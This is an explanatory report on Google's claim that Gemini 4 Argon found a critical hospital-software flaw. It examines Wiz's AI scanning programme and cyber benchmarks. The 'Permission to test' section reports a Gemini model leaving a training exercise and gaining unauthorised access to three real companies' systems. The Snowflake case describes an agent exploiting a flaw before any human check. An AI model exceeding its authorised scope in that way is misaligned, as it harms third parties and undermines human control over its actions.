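# Google's report that Gemini 4 Argon found a critical flaw in hospital software

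## What did Google say its model found?

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, the new top model in its Gemini family of general-purpose AI, on 30 September 2026. It came nearly a year after the previous generation, Gemini 3, as Mills reported in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (2026). Along with the usual test scores, Google reported that Argon had found a critical vulnerability, the most serious grade of weakness, in software that hospitals around the world use. The vulnerability exposed sensitive personal information. Argon found it through Scan for Good, a free scanning programme run by Wiz, a security company that Google owns.

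The claim comes from Google's launch post, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), by Koray Kavukcuoglu, the company's chief AI architect. The post introduced a model for "real-world coding, enterprise knowledge work and cyber defense". Riley (2026), in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*, quotes the post's statement that a release at this level of ability "requires a phased approach". So at first only Google's own teams and a group of vetted cybersecurity defenders could use Argon. Two weeks later, a second post by Kavukcuoglu, also titled *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) and dated 13 October, announced access for developers, companies, scientists and consumers.

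### The wording of the claim

Google credits Argon with discovering "a critical vulnerability exposing sensitive personal information" in a healthcare program that hospitals around the world use (Zorz, 2026). Google says earlier frontier models, meaning the most capable general AI models at a given time, had failed to spot the flaw. The fullest press account of the finding, Zorz's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, appeared on 1 October. It adds that Google neither named the software nor said whether anyone had patched the flaw.

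Other outlets shortened the claim. In *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, also published on 1 October, Kovacs (2026) summarized it as a critical vulnerability in software used by hospitals worldwide. A day later, the hospital trade press ran *Google says new Gemini model found critical flaw in hospital software*, in which Bruce (2026) described a flaw "exposing sensitive data" and noted that the software's maker was unnamed. Mills's launch-day article about the model's place in the race with OpenAI and Anthropic did not mention the flaw.

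These versions differ a little. Bruce's "hospital software" sounds like it was made only for hospitals, while Zorz's wording is closer to "healthcare software used by hospitals", which could also run in clinics or laboratories. Zorz's wording is safer to use because it is the most detailed.

All three journalists attribute the finding to Google, so their articles are good evidence of what the company announced but add very little evidence that the announcement is accurate. Zorz reports no confirmation from a hospital, the vendor or a security researcher outside Google. Google made the claim while launching a product, when, according to Mills, it was trying to catch up with its rivals, and it chose which details to include. These circumstances are no reason to think the claim is false, and Wiz's researchers routinely find flaws of this general kind.

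### Vulnerability, exposure, breach and patch

The meaning of Google's claim depends largely on a few terms that people outside computer security tend to use interchangeably. An invented example, unrelated to the product in Google's claim, shows how they differ.

Suppose a hospital called Northfield buys a program for storing blood-test results. Staff read the results on a web page that should require a password but, because of a programming mistake, does not. The mistake is a *vulnerability*, a weakness in software or its set-up that someone could use to do what they are not permitted to do. Northfield has put the page on the public internet, so any stranger who finds it can read the results. That is an *exposure*, which means that data is accessible to people who should not have access to it. The exposure begins when the page goes online and lasts until someone closes it off, even if no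 stranger ever looks. If a stranger opens the page and copies the results, Northfield has suffered a *breach*. The vendor can then write a *patch*, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, here by restoring the password check.

Now suppose a second hospital, Southfield, runs the same program on an internal network that outsiders cannot reach. Southfield has the vulnerability too, but only people already on that network can get to its results. The same flaw can therefore be much less dangerous for one hospital than for another where the danger is serious.

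An exposure can also arise without any mistake by the vendor. A technician at Northfield might turn off the password during a test and forget to turn it back on. A patch wouldn't help, because the program is working as intended. Northfield would have to change the setting. Ami Luttwak and Gal Nagli of Wiz regard this kind of problem as common. In *Scan for Good* (2026), they argue that critical risk often comes from a combination of settings, permissions and program behaviour, each of which looks harmless on its own.

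Google described a vulnerability that exposed sensitive personal information, but it did not say whether anyone had taken that information. Zorz reports nothing to suggest that anyone did. Someone examining a system from outside can often show that information is within reach, but usually needs the operator's access records to learn whether anyone else has already reached it.

"Sensitive personal information" is also a broad phrase that need not refer to medical records, or even to patients. Six days before the Argon launch, Luttwak and Nagli published two earlier hospital cases from Scan for Good that show the range. At a public hospital, a weakness exposed staff contact details and let anyone online control a hospital-wide mobile alert channel. At a private hospital, the exposed information included patient identifiers, clinical information and the signatures on consent forms.

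Those two cases are easy to confuse with the Argon finding because they involve the same programme, the same kind of institution and nearly the same week. Luttwak and Nagli describe each as a problem at a single hospital that Wiz helped the hospital fix. Google's claim is about a product that many hospitals use. If the mistake is in the product itself, every hospital running an affected version has it, but whether each is exposed depends on how it set the product up, as with Northfield and Southfield.

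It is impossible to tell from the word "worldwide" how many hospitals that might be. In 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned of a critical flaw in Orthanc, a free program that stores medical images and sends them between machines. According to SecurityWeek's *Orthanc Server Vulnerability Poses Risk to Medical Data, Healthcare Operations*, Orthanc is also used worldwide in healthcare. But CISA named the product, gave the flaw a number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities (a CVE number, here CVE-2025-0896) and stated that versions before 1.5.8 were affected. A hospital technician could use those details to find out in a few minutes whether the notice applied, but Google's announcement included nothing that would allow such a check.

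### Who called the flaw critical

"Critical" is the highest severity label for a software flaw, and it can come from a published scoring system or from the finder's own judgement. The most widely used system, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rates flaws from 0 to 10. An assessor answers a fixed set of questions about whether an attacker can work over a network or must be physically present, whether the attacker needs an account or an unwitting user's help, and how far the flaw lets the attacker read data, alter it or stop the system from working. A formula turns the answers into a score. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as high, and scores of 9.0 and above count as critical.

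The two can differ, especially when a flaw exposes personal data. Under version 3.1 of CVSS, Northfield's missing password check scores 7.5, which is high rather than critical, if strangers can read every result but cannot change or delete anything. Once the assessor has marked the loss of confidentiality as high, the kind of data exposed doesn't affect the score. A researcher who opened the page and saw thousands of patients' HIV tests might still call the flaw critical, and few people at the hospital would object.

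Google labeled the Argon finding "critical." Zorz's account includes no CVSS score or CVE number, and it does not make clear whether the model, Wiz's researchers or someone else at the company chose the label. It therefore shows that Google considers the flaw very serious, but readers cannot use it to compare this flaw with others labeled critical.

A warning from January 2026 shows what such a comparison would need. H-ISAC, an organisation through which health bodies share news of cyber threats, alerted its members to a flaw in telnetd, an old program for logging in to computers remotely. H-ISAC's *Active Exploitations of an 11-Year-Old Critical Telnetd Vulnerability* (2026) gave the flaw's CVE number, its CVSS score of 9.8, the name of the researcher who had reported it and the date of that report. It also warned that attackers were already using the flaw and told hospitals what to do about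 it. Google published none of these details about its own finding. There can be good reasons to withhold them while a flaw is still unfixed, but without them Google's description of the flaw as "critical" is an unsupported assertion.

### The vendor, the fix and the date

Zorz does not report that Google or Wiz told the vendor about the flaw. Bruce's summary shows only that Google left the vendor's name out of the announcement. Google could have notified the vendor and still chosen not to name it publicly.

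Wiz seems very likely to have told the vendor privately, though no statement by Google or Wiz about this particular flaw confirms it. Luttwak and Nagli wrote on 24 September, six days before Google's announcement, that Wiz had privately disclosed every example in their post so that the affected organisation could fix it. Their statement covers only those examples, but it would be odd for Wiz to handle a critical flaw in hospital software differently.

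Google also did not say that the hospital flaw has been fixed, only that Argon found it. The coverage could easily leave readers thinking otherwise. Google says that Argon can find, confirm and patch critical vulnerabilities without human help, and Zorz's headline repeats the point. Zorz also describes Scan for Good as a programme that fixes what it finds at no charge, and Geller (2026), in *Wiz uses AI to find vulnerabilities in railroads, hospitals and other critical infrastructure*, likewise presents it as a free service. For a commercial product, though, the vendor normally has to issue the patch, even if an AI model could write it on its own.

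Even "patched" may mean only that the vendor has released a patch, which many customers have yet to install. H-ISAC's *BeyondTrust Patches Critical Authentication Bypass Flaws in Remote Access Software* (2026) describes such a case, unrelated to Google's finding. BeyondTrust, which makes software for controlling computers remotely, had protected the customers whose systems it hosts by 21 April 2026. Customers who ran the software on their own machines had to install the update themselves, and in July H-ISAC was still passing on the company's plea that they do so. If hospitals run the product in Google's claim on their own computers, a released patch would not fix the flaw at a hospital until it was installed there.

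Google did not say when Argon found the flaw either. The discovery came no later than the announcement on 30 September, and probably not much earlier, since Tulsee Doshi, head of Gemini products at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, told Mills that Google staff had been testing the model "in recent weeks". The flaw could have been in the software for years before Argon found it, since the telnetd flaw was 11 years old when a researcher reported it.

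The table sets out the claim as it stood in Zorz's report of 1 October 2026.

| Matter | What Google stated | What it left unstated |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Healthcare software | Name and version |
| Vendor | Nothing | Name, and whether anyone had notified it |
| Reach | Hospitals use it worldwide | Number of hospitals or patients |
| Severity | Critical | Score, and who assigned the label |
| Type of flaw | It exposes sensitive personal information | The underlying weakness, and whose information |
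| Earlier searches | Earlier frontier models missed it | Which models, and under what conditions |
| Date found | Nothing | The date |
| Misuse | Nothing | Whether anyone had obtained the data |
| Fix | Nothing | Whether a patch exists, and whether hospitals have installed it |

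## How does Wiz's Scan for Good programme find and confirm flaws?

Google has said little about how Argon found the hospital flaw, but Wiz has described the programme behind the discovery. Scan for Good, which Wiz launched on 24 September 2026, uses AI agents to look for weaknesses in systems that the public depends on and anyone can reach over the internet. These agents are models that use software tools to carry out many steps on their own. Wiz's researchers check what the agents find, and the company then helps the affected organisation fix the flaws.

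### Whom the programme serves

Wiz set up Scan for Good for hospitals, public services, nonprofits and operators of critical infrastructure such as railways and utilities. Geller reports that Wiz invited all infrastructure operators to apply for the free scans. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that such organisations have long lacked the money, staff and time to maintain their defences. Three weeks before Wiz's launch, OpenAI had offered water systems, electricity providers and local governments subsidised access to its models. A hospital that accepts an offer like OpenAI's still needs someone who can choose the right systems for the model to examine and assess its findings. Wiz does that work itself, which probably suits a small hospital better.

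The programme also covers large technology companies whose services many others rely on. Luttwak and Nagli list a cloud provider and a website-building platform among the early cases.

Google DeepMind is Wiz's partner in the programme. At the launch, Raluca Ada Popa, who heads Gemini security there, said the partners would work over the coming months to expand the programme worldwide. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has a looser connection. Luttwak and Nagli thank it for "collaboration and guidance", and their post includes a statement from its acting director, Nick Andersen. He supports the lawful use of AI to find vulnerabilities faster, but does not mention CISA choosing organisations, running scans or checking results, so his statement is not evidence that the findings are accurate.

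### Harmless settings that become dangerous together

Luttwak and Nagli examined running applications on the public internet, whereas much of the attention to AI in security has gone to models that read source code to find zero-days, which are vulnerabilities with no fix yet. They argue that harmless-looking settings in these applications can combine into a serious risk, and that tracing such a combination used to take an expert a long time. AI makes it much easier for both attackers and defenders.

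Northfield, the invented hospital, illustrates their point. It keeps a folder of patient leaflets that anyone online may download. A separate program copies the appointment list every night to whichever folder has the most room. Each arrangement is reasonable on its own, but one night the program picks the leaflet folder and puts the whole appointment list on the public internet. A reviewer could read the code of either program and see nothing wrong, while someone looking at the folder from outside would notice the problem at once.

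Other flaws are in the code itself. In October 2026, *PHP2Shell* (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, 2026) reported that Wiz's researchers had used AI to help find critical vulnerabilities in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. Every version of PHP from the past decade had at least one of them, so a site could be vulnerable whatever application it ran, even if its owner had got every setting right. PHP's maintainers released a patch on the day Wiz published its findings.

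Google Cloud's guide for companies, *Vulnerability management with AI*, lists scanning for external vulnerabilities as one of its main tasks. Google also works with open-source maintainers and hardware makers to find bugs with AI.

Google describes the Argon finding as a flaw in a product, as with PHP, but it came through a programme that examines live systems. One of the early cases was similar. On the website-building platform, Wiz found a zero-day in a payments service that many online shops shared. The flaw exposed customers' names and partial card numbers at several shops, and Wiz confirmed that it affected the whole platform. So a search from the outside can find a flaw in a product rather than in one customer's set-up.

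### Permission to test

Luttwak and Nagli say that Wiz examines public websites and applications "where authorized". According to Antipov (2026), in *Google направит ИИ-хакеров на больницы и транспорт*, an article in the Russian security press, Wiz allows a test only if the owner has expressly agreed to it, already runs a bug-bounty programme, or has a disclosure policy that covers it. A bug-bounty programme pays outsiders for reporting flaws, and a disclosure policy tells them what they may test and where to send a report. A hospital with such a policy could therefore hear from Wiz without having applied.

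Keeping an AI agent within its permitted scope is a practical problem as well as a legal one. Antipov cites a recent incident in which a Gemini model went outside a training exercise and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real companies because it treated their servers as part of the exercise. Antipov concludes that the safety of Scan for Good depends mainly on technical limits and human control, and the incident supports that view.

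### The search by the Red Agent

The programme's main tool is the Wiz Red Agent. Antipov reports that at launch it worked alongside Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a model specialised for security. Wiz also sells the Red Agent to companies as an automated substitute for penetration testers, the specialists they hire to attack their systems.

The agent first maps the web pages and interfaces that an organisation has online, including any that its staff have forgotten. It then tests them, using each response to decide what to try next. If it finds an access key that someone has left in public, it checks whether the key still works and how much it gives access to.

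Conventional scanners compare a system with a list of known flaws, so they tend to miss a mistake unique to one hospital's website. A human tester can find such a mistake, but a manual test is expensive, takes weeks and covers the site only as it was when tested.

Wiz has published some figures from the Red Agent's trial period with customers:

- It found more than 10,000 confirmed critical risks that an outsider could have exploited without logging in.
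- Of the organisations that switched it on, 70% learned of a high or critical vulnerability they had not known about.
- For 35% of organisations, the first confirmed critical vulnerability turned up within an hour.
- On its busiest day it scanned 350,000 websites and other assets and processed 480 billion tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes.

The last of these is about 1.4 million tokens per asset, or roughly ten novels' worth of text. No human team could examine that many systems as closely in a day.

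The results may not carry over to Scan for Good. When a customer uses the Red Agent, it can draw on what Wiz already knows about the customer's internal systems, including code and cloud settings. Wiz lacks this information for a hospital that is not a customer, and an agent that sees only the hospital's public-facing systems will probably miss more.

### From a finding to a repair

In one of the two hospital cases, the programme's AI systems found an unsafe upload on a private hospital's public website for booking appointments. The flaw gave control of a hospital server and exposed patients' information. Wiz's researchers confirmed the finding, reported it privately to the hospital, and then worked with the hospital on the repair. Luttwak and Nagli describe the case in a single sentence, without naming the hospital or saying which form of permission covered the test.

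Confirming a flaw needs care, because a tester who controls a server could copy everything on it. Luttwak and Nagli say the researchers went only far enough to establish that the danger was real. In another case, where a municipality's data service exposed residents' records, they confirmed the risk without collecting the records in bulk. Antipov says the agents must also stop once they have minimal proof. A person then checks each finding, weighs the consequences and decides how to report it. Even minimal proof can involve an outsider seeing a real patient's details, though that is a far smaller intrusion than copying the database.

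The Snowflake case, the only early one in which the company is named, shows most clearly how much the agent does before a person steps in. At Snowflake, a data storage and analysis company, the Red Agent found a flaw five days after it went live. The agent exploited the flaw, confirmed that it could reach sensitive data in an internal issue tracker and worked out how far the access extended, "all without human intervention", according to Luttwak and Nagli. In this case, at least, the human check seems to have come after the agent had entered the system. Antipov reports that Snowflake fixed the flaw the day Wiz reported it, replaced the compromised key and found no sign in its records that anyone else had got in.

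Repairs can be simple. A national archive had left an administrator's key on a public web server, and Wiz helped it correct the permissions, which required no new software.

### What the early results are worth

By launch day, Luttwak and Nagli write, organisations had fixed hundreds of exposures as a result of the programme. The five public-interest cases in their post were serious:

| Organisation | What an outsider could reach |
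|---|---|
| National archive | Power to read, change and delete 8.8 million files |
| Public hospital | Staff contact details and control of a mobile alert channel |
| Private hospital | Control of a server, with patients' clinical information and signatures |
| Municipality | Personal, health and financial information on about 5,000 elderly residents |
| Rail operator | Control of routes, schedules, announcements and administrators' accounts |

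These cases are good evidence that important public bodies leave dangerous openings on the internet and that AI agents can find them. They are weaker evidence for Wiz's argument that harmless settings can become dangerous in combination. An administrator's key on a public web server is dangerous by itself, and so are missing access controls on a hospital's alert channel. The rail case is closer to a chain, since a leaked database exposed administrators' active sessions, which gave control of the service. Most of the cases look like simple mistakes that nobody had noticed, though the full technical histories may be more complicated than Wiz's short descriptions.

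Wiz also chose which cases to publish. Press coverage doesn't provide a separate check, because *AI scanning tools found security gaps at rail operator and hospitals* (DiMolfetta, 2026) attributes the findings to Wiz. Wiz doesn't say how many organisations it scanned to reach "hundreds" of fixes. If it scanned 500, serious exposures are very common among public bodies, but if it scanned 50,000, either most were fairly secure or the agents missed a great deal.

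Wiz gives no false-alarm rate either. It counts the 10,000 risks from the Red Agent's trial as confirmed, and the figure leaves out any alerts that turned out to be wrong. False alarms matter because a hospital with two IT staff might spend a week investigating one.

Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, a free service for open-source software, shows the trade-off between checking reports and sending them quickly. Anthropic normally has people review its models' reports before sending them out, so that false alarms do not overwhelm the volunteers and companies who maintain the software. It had reviewed over 6,000 reports by October 2026, and it admits that this slows reporting. Maintainers who can handle unchecked reports may sign up to receive them directly. Wiz has a person check every finding, which is better for organisations with few security staff, but the number of researchers limits how far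 the programme can grow.

### How Argon fits in

Zorz reports that Wiz is using Argon through Scan for Good, but little else about the arrangement is public. Wiz may have put Argon inside the Red Agent in place of Flash Cyber, or its researchers may have used the model separately. The launch post is consistent with either, since Luttwak and Nagli mention "additional internal AI research capabilities" alongside the Red Agent. It is also unclear whether Argon had the product's source code or probed a running system from outside without it, which is called black-box testing. Wiz compared Argon with Flash Cyber in a black-box test, but that test was internal and does not show how Argon found the hospital flaw.

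Google's remark that earlier frontier models had missed the flaw is hard to interpret because these details are not public. If Wiz ran several models on the same system with the same tools and time, Argon's success would be some evidence that it is better at finding such flaws. If the earlier models only checked the product in a routine scan, a longer search or better instructions could explain the difference as much as the model does.

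No source connects either of the two hospital cases with Argon's discovery. The dates allow for a link, because Google's staff were already testing Argon when Wiz published the cases. But Luttwak and Nagli credit the cases to the AI systems powering the programme without mentioning Argon, and neither Zorz nor Bruce links them to Google's later claim.

### Whose permission covers a vendor's product

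Wiz's permission rule is easy to apply to the private hospital's booking site, because the hospital can agree to a test of its own server. The rule is harder to apply to a product that one company makes and many hospitals use, like the one in Google's claim.

Whose permission Wiz needs depends on where the product runs. If Northfield runs it on its own machines, Northfield can authorise the testing, although the vendor's licence may restrict it. If the vendor hosts the product for all its customers, Northfield does not own the server, which may also hold other hospitals' patient records, so Wiz would need the vendor's agreement or a disclosure policy that covers the service. Wiz could avoid live systems and patient data by testing a copy on its own computers. That is straightforward with PHP, which anyone can download, but a company that is not a customer may struggle to obtain commercial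 hospital software.

After the first discovery, someone has to examine a second installation to show that the fault lies in the product and not just in the way Northfield set it up. Northfield cannot give permission for a test at Southfield. The payments case was simpler because the shops all shared one service on one platform. For software that hospitals run themselves, Wiz would have to ask another hospital or leave the check to the vendor. The vendor is the better choice, since it can reproduce the fault on a test system with invented patients.

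Neither Google nor Wiz has said who gave permission in the Argon case. Anthropic's service avoids part of the problem by having software maintainers sign up for scans of their own code. Hospital software vendors could do something similar by publishing disclosure policies that cover their products, but those policies would not give Wiz permission to enter a hospital's own network.

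## How good is Gemini 4 Argon at finding vulnerabilities?

Argon is about as good at security work as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which puts it among the strongest models of autumn 2026. There is less evidence on how well it finds flaws that nobody has reported, as Google says it did in the hospital software, because most published tests measure something else.

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, Epoch AI's analysis of a rival model from Anthropic, distinguishes discovery (finding a weakness) from exploit development (working out how to use it). Repair is a third skill. At Northfield, the invented hospital whose results page lacked a password check, finding the page was nearly all an attacker had to do, because anyone who came across it could read it. Other flaws are easy to notice but very hard to turn into an attack. A model's score on one of these skills is therefore a poor guide to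 the others.

### Why a long run could help

Google built Argon to work as an agent on long tasks. It raised the output limit, the most text the model can produce in one response, from 64,000 tokens to 1 million, or from less than half a novel to about seven novels. The limit covers both the model's reasoning and its final answer. According to Zorz, Google says Argon can generate hundreds of thousands of tokens of reasoning and text in a single run.

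This could matter in a large system, where the parts of a problem may be in widely separated files. Suppose an agent reads the Northfield program that copies the appointment list to the emptiest folder. The copying looks unimportant until the agent finds, hundreds of files later, that one of the folders is public. If the model has reached its output limit by then, the software around it may have started a new response from a summary, which could easily leave out a detail that seemed harmless.

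The benefit is probably smaller than the sixteenfold increase suggests, because agents could already get past the old limit by producing many responses in a row and saving notes between them. Cost also matters. At Argon's introductory price of $10 per million output tokens, a run that used the whole limit would cost $10 plus the charge for input, so someone with a fixed budget has to choose between one long search and several short ones.

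Google DeepMind has published Argon's score on GraphWalks, a test in which a model reads a long list of links between points and works out which points can be reached from a given start. On lists of 256,000 to 1 million tokens, Argon scored 84.2%, GPT-6 Astra 71.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 66.8%. This is good evidence that Argon can connect facts that are far apart in a long text, but weaker evidence that it would recognise that a particular connection is dangerous.

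### What the public tests measure

The main security score Google reported at launch was Argon's 68% on CWE-bench v1, which tied for first place. CWE stands for Common Weakness Enumeration, a public list of the kinds of mistakes that make software vulnerable. The benchmark tests how well a model fixes vulnerabilities, so the score is more direct evidence for Google's statement that Argon can patch flaws than for its statement that Argon can find them.

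Google DeepMind later published these scores alongside those of a newer Gemini model, Carbon:

| Model | CWE-bench | ExploitGym | SEC-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 71.0% | 54.8% | 88.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 68.0% | 42.0% | 83.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.0% | 42.4% | 85.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.0% | 34.5% | not given |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.0% | not given | not given |

*ExploitGym* measures exploit development. The agent receives an input that already triggers a vulnerability and has to turn it into an attack with a concrete effect, such as opening a file without permission. It doesn't have to find the vulnerability itself. SEC-bench Pro is another set of security tasks. Argon and Astra are within two points of each other in every column, which is too close to call either the better model. Carbon has a larger lead of almost 13 points on ExploitGym, so Argon is no longer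 Google's strongest model for this work.

Google DeepMind also reports that another Gemini 4 model, Neon, scored 70.7% on CWE-bench v2, but that score can't be compared with Argon's 68% on v1. Claude Opus 5.5 scored almost the same on both versions, 67.0% and 67.1%, so they may be about equally hard, but one model's results aren't enough to convert scores between them.

The best outside evidence comes from Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), where agents have to find security bugs and then patch them. On 5 November, Argon was third in version 1.1 of the benchmark with 77.86%, behind a model called Wonder with 80.36% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol with 77.98%. Argon took an average of 19 minutes and $5.11 per test, while GPT-6 Sol took 12 minutes and $1.34 for practically the same result.

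This result deserves more weight than the launch scores because Vals AI is not part of Google and its test includes finding vulnerabilities. It supports the view that Argon is very good, but not that it is far ahead of earlier models, because GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI's previous generation, scored 76.31%.

In Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, Slater, an executive whose company sells simulated attacks by AI, calls public security benchmarks "totally saturated" and "useless". The company had reached that view by the end of 2025, after its agents beat every public benchmark within four weeks. Scores of 42% and 68% show that the newer tests are not saturated, but Slater's other complaint still applies to them, that few tests resemble a real organisation's systems, with their defences, forgotten servers and years of odd settings.

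### From Flash Cyber to Argon

Argon followed two smaller Gemini models that Google had specialised for security. Google announced the first, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, on 21 July 2026. Flash is Google's line of cheaper, faster models, and Google relied on this one's low price to let its code-repair agent, CodeMender, call the model up to five times before producing a single final report (Google DeepMind, 2026).

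Google tested that arrangement on *CyberGym*, a benchmark of 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. The agent gets the project's code and a written description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. This is easier than discovering a flaw, because the agent knows what to look for. Even so, the best systems solved only about 20% of the tasks in the first published results.

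Scores have since risen sharply. By August 2026 the security company TrendAI reported 97% for its own system, partly by using methods other than AI. Conventional methods alone solved nearly a third of the tasks, and fuzzing, which means feeding a program many varied inputs until something breaks, did better than hours of AI reasoning on about a quarter of them. TrendAI also says that leading entrants combine three to seven models. A CyberGym score therefore measures a whole system rather than a single model. Google called CodeMender with 3.5 Flash Cyber "competitive" with much larger models, but it used scores reported by those models' makers, who may have allowed more or fewer attempts.

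Google's other tests of 3.5 Flash Cyber were closer to real vulnerability discovery. Big Sleep, a Google team that uses AI to hunt for vulnerabilities, built a test from critical, hard-to-find flaws in complex programs such as the Chrome and Safari browsers. With one attempt per flaw, 3.5 Flash Cyber clearly beat the ordinary 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash. Google also tested it on changes to Chrome's code, using undisclosed vulnerabilities. This is a valuable precaution because a model may remember a public flaw from its training.

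Google released 3.8 Flash Cyber, a security model, in September, together with a general model, 3.8 Flash. Vellum's *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained* notes that 3.8 Flash is weak on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long tasks for agents, where it scored 19.1% against 51.8% for Claude Opus 5. Google DeepMind lists Argon at 57.1% on the same version of the test. The testers may have used different set-ups, and Flash Cyber may do better than 3.8 Flash, but the 38-point gap suggests that Argon improves on the Flash line most in long tasks.

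At Argon's launch, Google reported two internal tests of how well it finds vulnerabilities. One covered complex codebases in 20 programming languages, but Zorz gives no score for it. Testing many languages is useful because a model that is excellent at one may be mediocre at another. The other was Wiz's black-box test on live web systems. Argon beat 3.8 Flash Cyber at all three stages: mapping what an outsider could reach, finding vulnerabilities there, and producing evidence that they were real.

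The black-box test resembles Scan for Good's work more closely than the other tests do, and it compares Argon with the model the programme had been using. But Zorz reports only that Argon found more flaws, not how many more.

Wiz's *Cyber Model Arena*, a public leaderboard, gives a better idea of the margin. Wiz tests each model on 327 tasks in four categories, with three runs per task and a limit of 1,000 seconds per run. It also varies the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and passes its instructions along. The scores below are the shares of single attempts that succeeded when Argon and 3.8 Flash Cyber used the same simple harness.

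| Category | Tasks | What the agent does | Argon | 3.8 Flash Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 221 | Finds the cause of a flaw in source code, or exploits a known flaw | 65.8% | 57.0% |
| Live interfaces | 54 | Finds and exploits flaws without source code | 85.8% | 85.2% |
| Web puzzles | 29 | Reads a practice site's code and attacks it | 74.7% | 90.8% |
| Cloud | 23 | Exploits mistaken settings in cloud services | 82.6% | 66.7% |
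| Average of the four | | | 77.2% | 74.9% |

Argon has the highest average of the 57 combinations of model and harness on the leaderboard, but its advantage over the older model, 3.8 Flash Cyber, varies by category. In the live-interface category, which is the nearest to black-box testing, the two models differ by one successful attempt out of 162. On the web puzzles, 3.8 Flash Cyber succeeded in 79 of 87 attempts and Argon in 65. Argon's largest gains over the older model were on code and cloud settings. The cloud result fits Luttwak and Nagli's interest in dangerous settings, though it is based on only 23 tasks.

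Wiz's average weights the four categories equally, so the 23 cloud tasks count as much as the 221 code tasks. If every task counted equally, Argon would score about 71% and 3.8 Flash Cyber about 65%, and Argon's lead would grow from two points to nearly six. Which average is more useful depends on the kinds of flaws a person expects the model to encounter.

The leaderboard is only a rough guide to Argon's ability. Its time limit is just under 17 minutes, so it doesn't test the long runs Google designed Argon for, and it may understate what the model can do in a search lasting days. Results also depend heavily on the harness, the software around the model. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 42% of attempts in the simple harness and 59.3% in Anthropic's own Claude Code, a far larger difference than the one between 3.8 Flash Cyber and Argon. Google owns Wiz, but Wiz publishes its method and includes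 results that are unflattering to Argon.

### The safety assessment

Google also tests its models' security skills to judge how much they might help an attacker. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels", thresholds at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. These levels are unrelated to the "critical" severity label on the hospital flaw.

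For the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, published in November 2025, Google DeepMind's researchers studied several high-impact cyberattacks, worked with experts to estimate what each step had cost, and considered how far AI could lower those costs. They drew on an earlier analysis of ordinary misuse, Google DeepMind (2025), which covered over 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks in 20 countries and identified seven typical kinds of attack. The researchers looked for the stages that hold attackers up, because speeding up an already easy stage adds little danger. They also wrote 50 test challenges.

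Before Argon, Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyber ability, which serves as an early warning, but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's own document.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a chapter on cybersecurity. It covers the threat models, the assessment against the critical capability level, testing by independent outsiders, and elicitation, which is the effort to get a model's best performance. Elicitation matters because a tester who gives a capable model poor tools or vague instructions may wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

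OpenAI ran into the limits of such testing with Astra. Shortly after new internal evaluations, and before releasing the model, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities under its own framework. This means that the tests and the experts' opinions no longer gave the company enough confidence that Astra fell below the threshold, which is a weaker claim than saying Astra reached it. OpenAI and Google define their thresholds separately, so the conclusion doesn't transfer to Argon. But the two models' security scores are so close that it would be strange to worry about only one of them.

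### Did earlier models really miss the flaw?

Google's most direct claim of progress is that earlier frontier models had missed the hospital flaw. Readers will probably take this to mean that those models weren't capable of finding it. That could well be true, but they could also have missed it for more mundane reasons.

A fair comparison would give each model the same version of the product, set up in the same way, and the same information about it, with equal time, budget and number of attempts. The models should also have either the same tools or the tools that suit each one best, given how much Claude Sonnet 5 gained from a change of harness. TrendAI similarly cites research in which different frameworks overlapped in less than half of the problems they solved.

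The number of attempts is easy to overlook and can change the result completely. AI models do not behave identically every time, so a model may find a flaw on one run and miss it on the next. Suppose that an old model and a new one are equally good, and that each has a 20% chance of finding a certain flaw in a single attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of finding the flaw at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.8ⁿ:

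| Attempts | Chance of finding the flaw at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 89% |

Now suppose the testers run the old model once, in a routine scan, and the new model ten times to see what it can do. The chance that the old model misses the flaw and the new one finds it is 0.8 × 0.89, or about 71%. The testers could then truthfully announce that the new model had found a flaw its predecessor missed, even though the two are equally good. If they ran each model once, the chance of that outcome would be only 16%.

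In practice, attempts are not fully independent, because a model that misunderstands a piece of code may misunderstand it the same way every time. When that happens, more attempts help less. Still, Wiz notes that extra attempts raise success rates on its leaderboard, and Google relied on repeated calls when it let CodeMender use 3.5 Flash Cyber up to five times.

A single example also leaves out the flaws that the old model found and the new one missed. If the two equal models each made one attempt at 100 such flaws, each would find about 16 that the other missed. A company launching the new model would naturally mention one of the 16 that only the new model found. On Wiz's web puzzles, 3.8 Flash Cyber succeeded so much more often than Argon that there must be attacks the older model carries out more reliably. So Argon's success with one flaw, even a very serious one, does not show that it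 is better at finding flaws overall.

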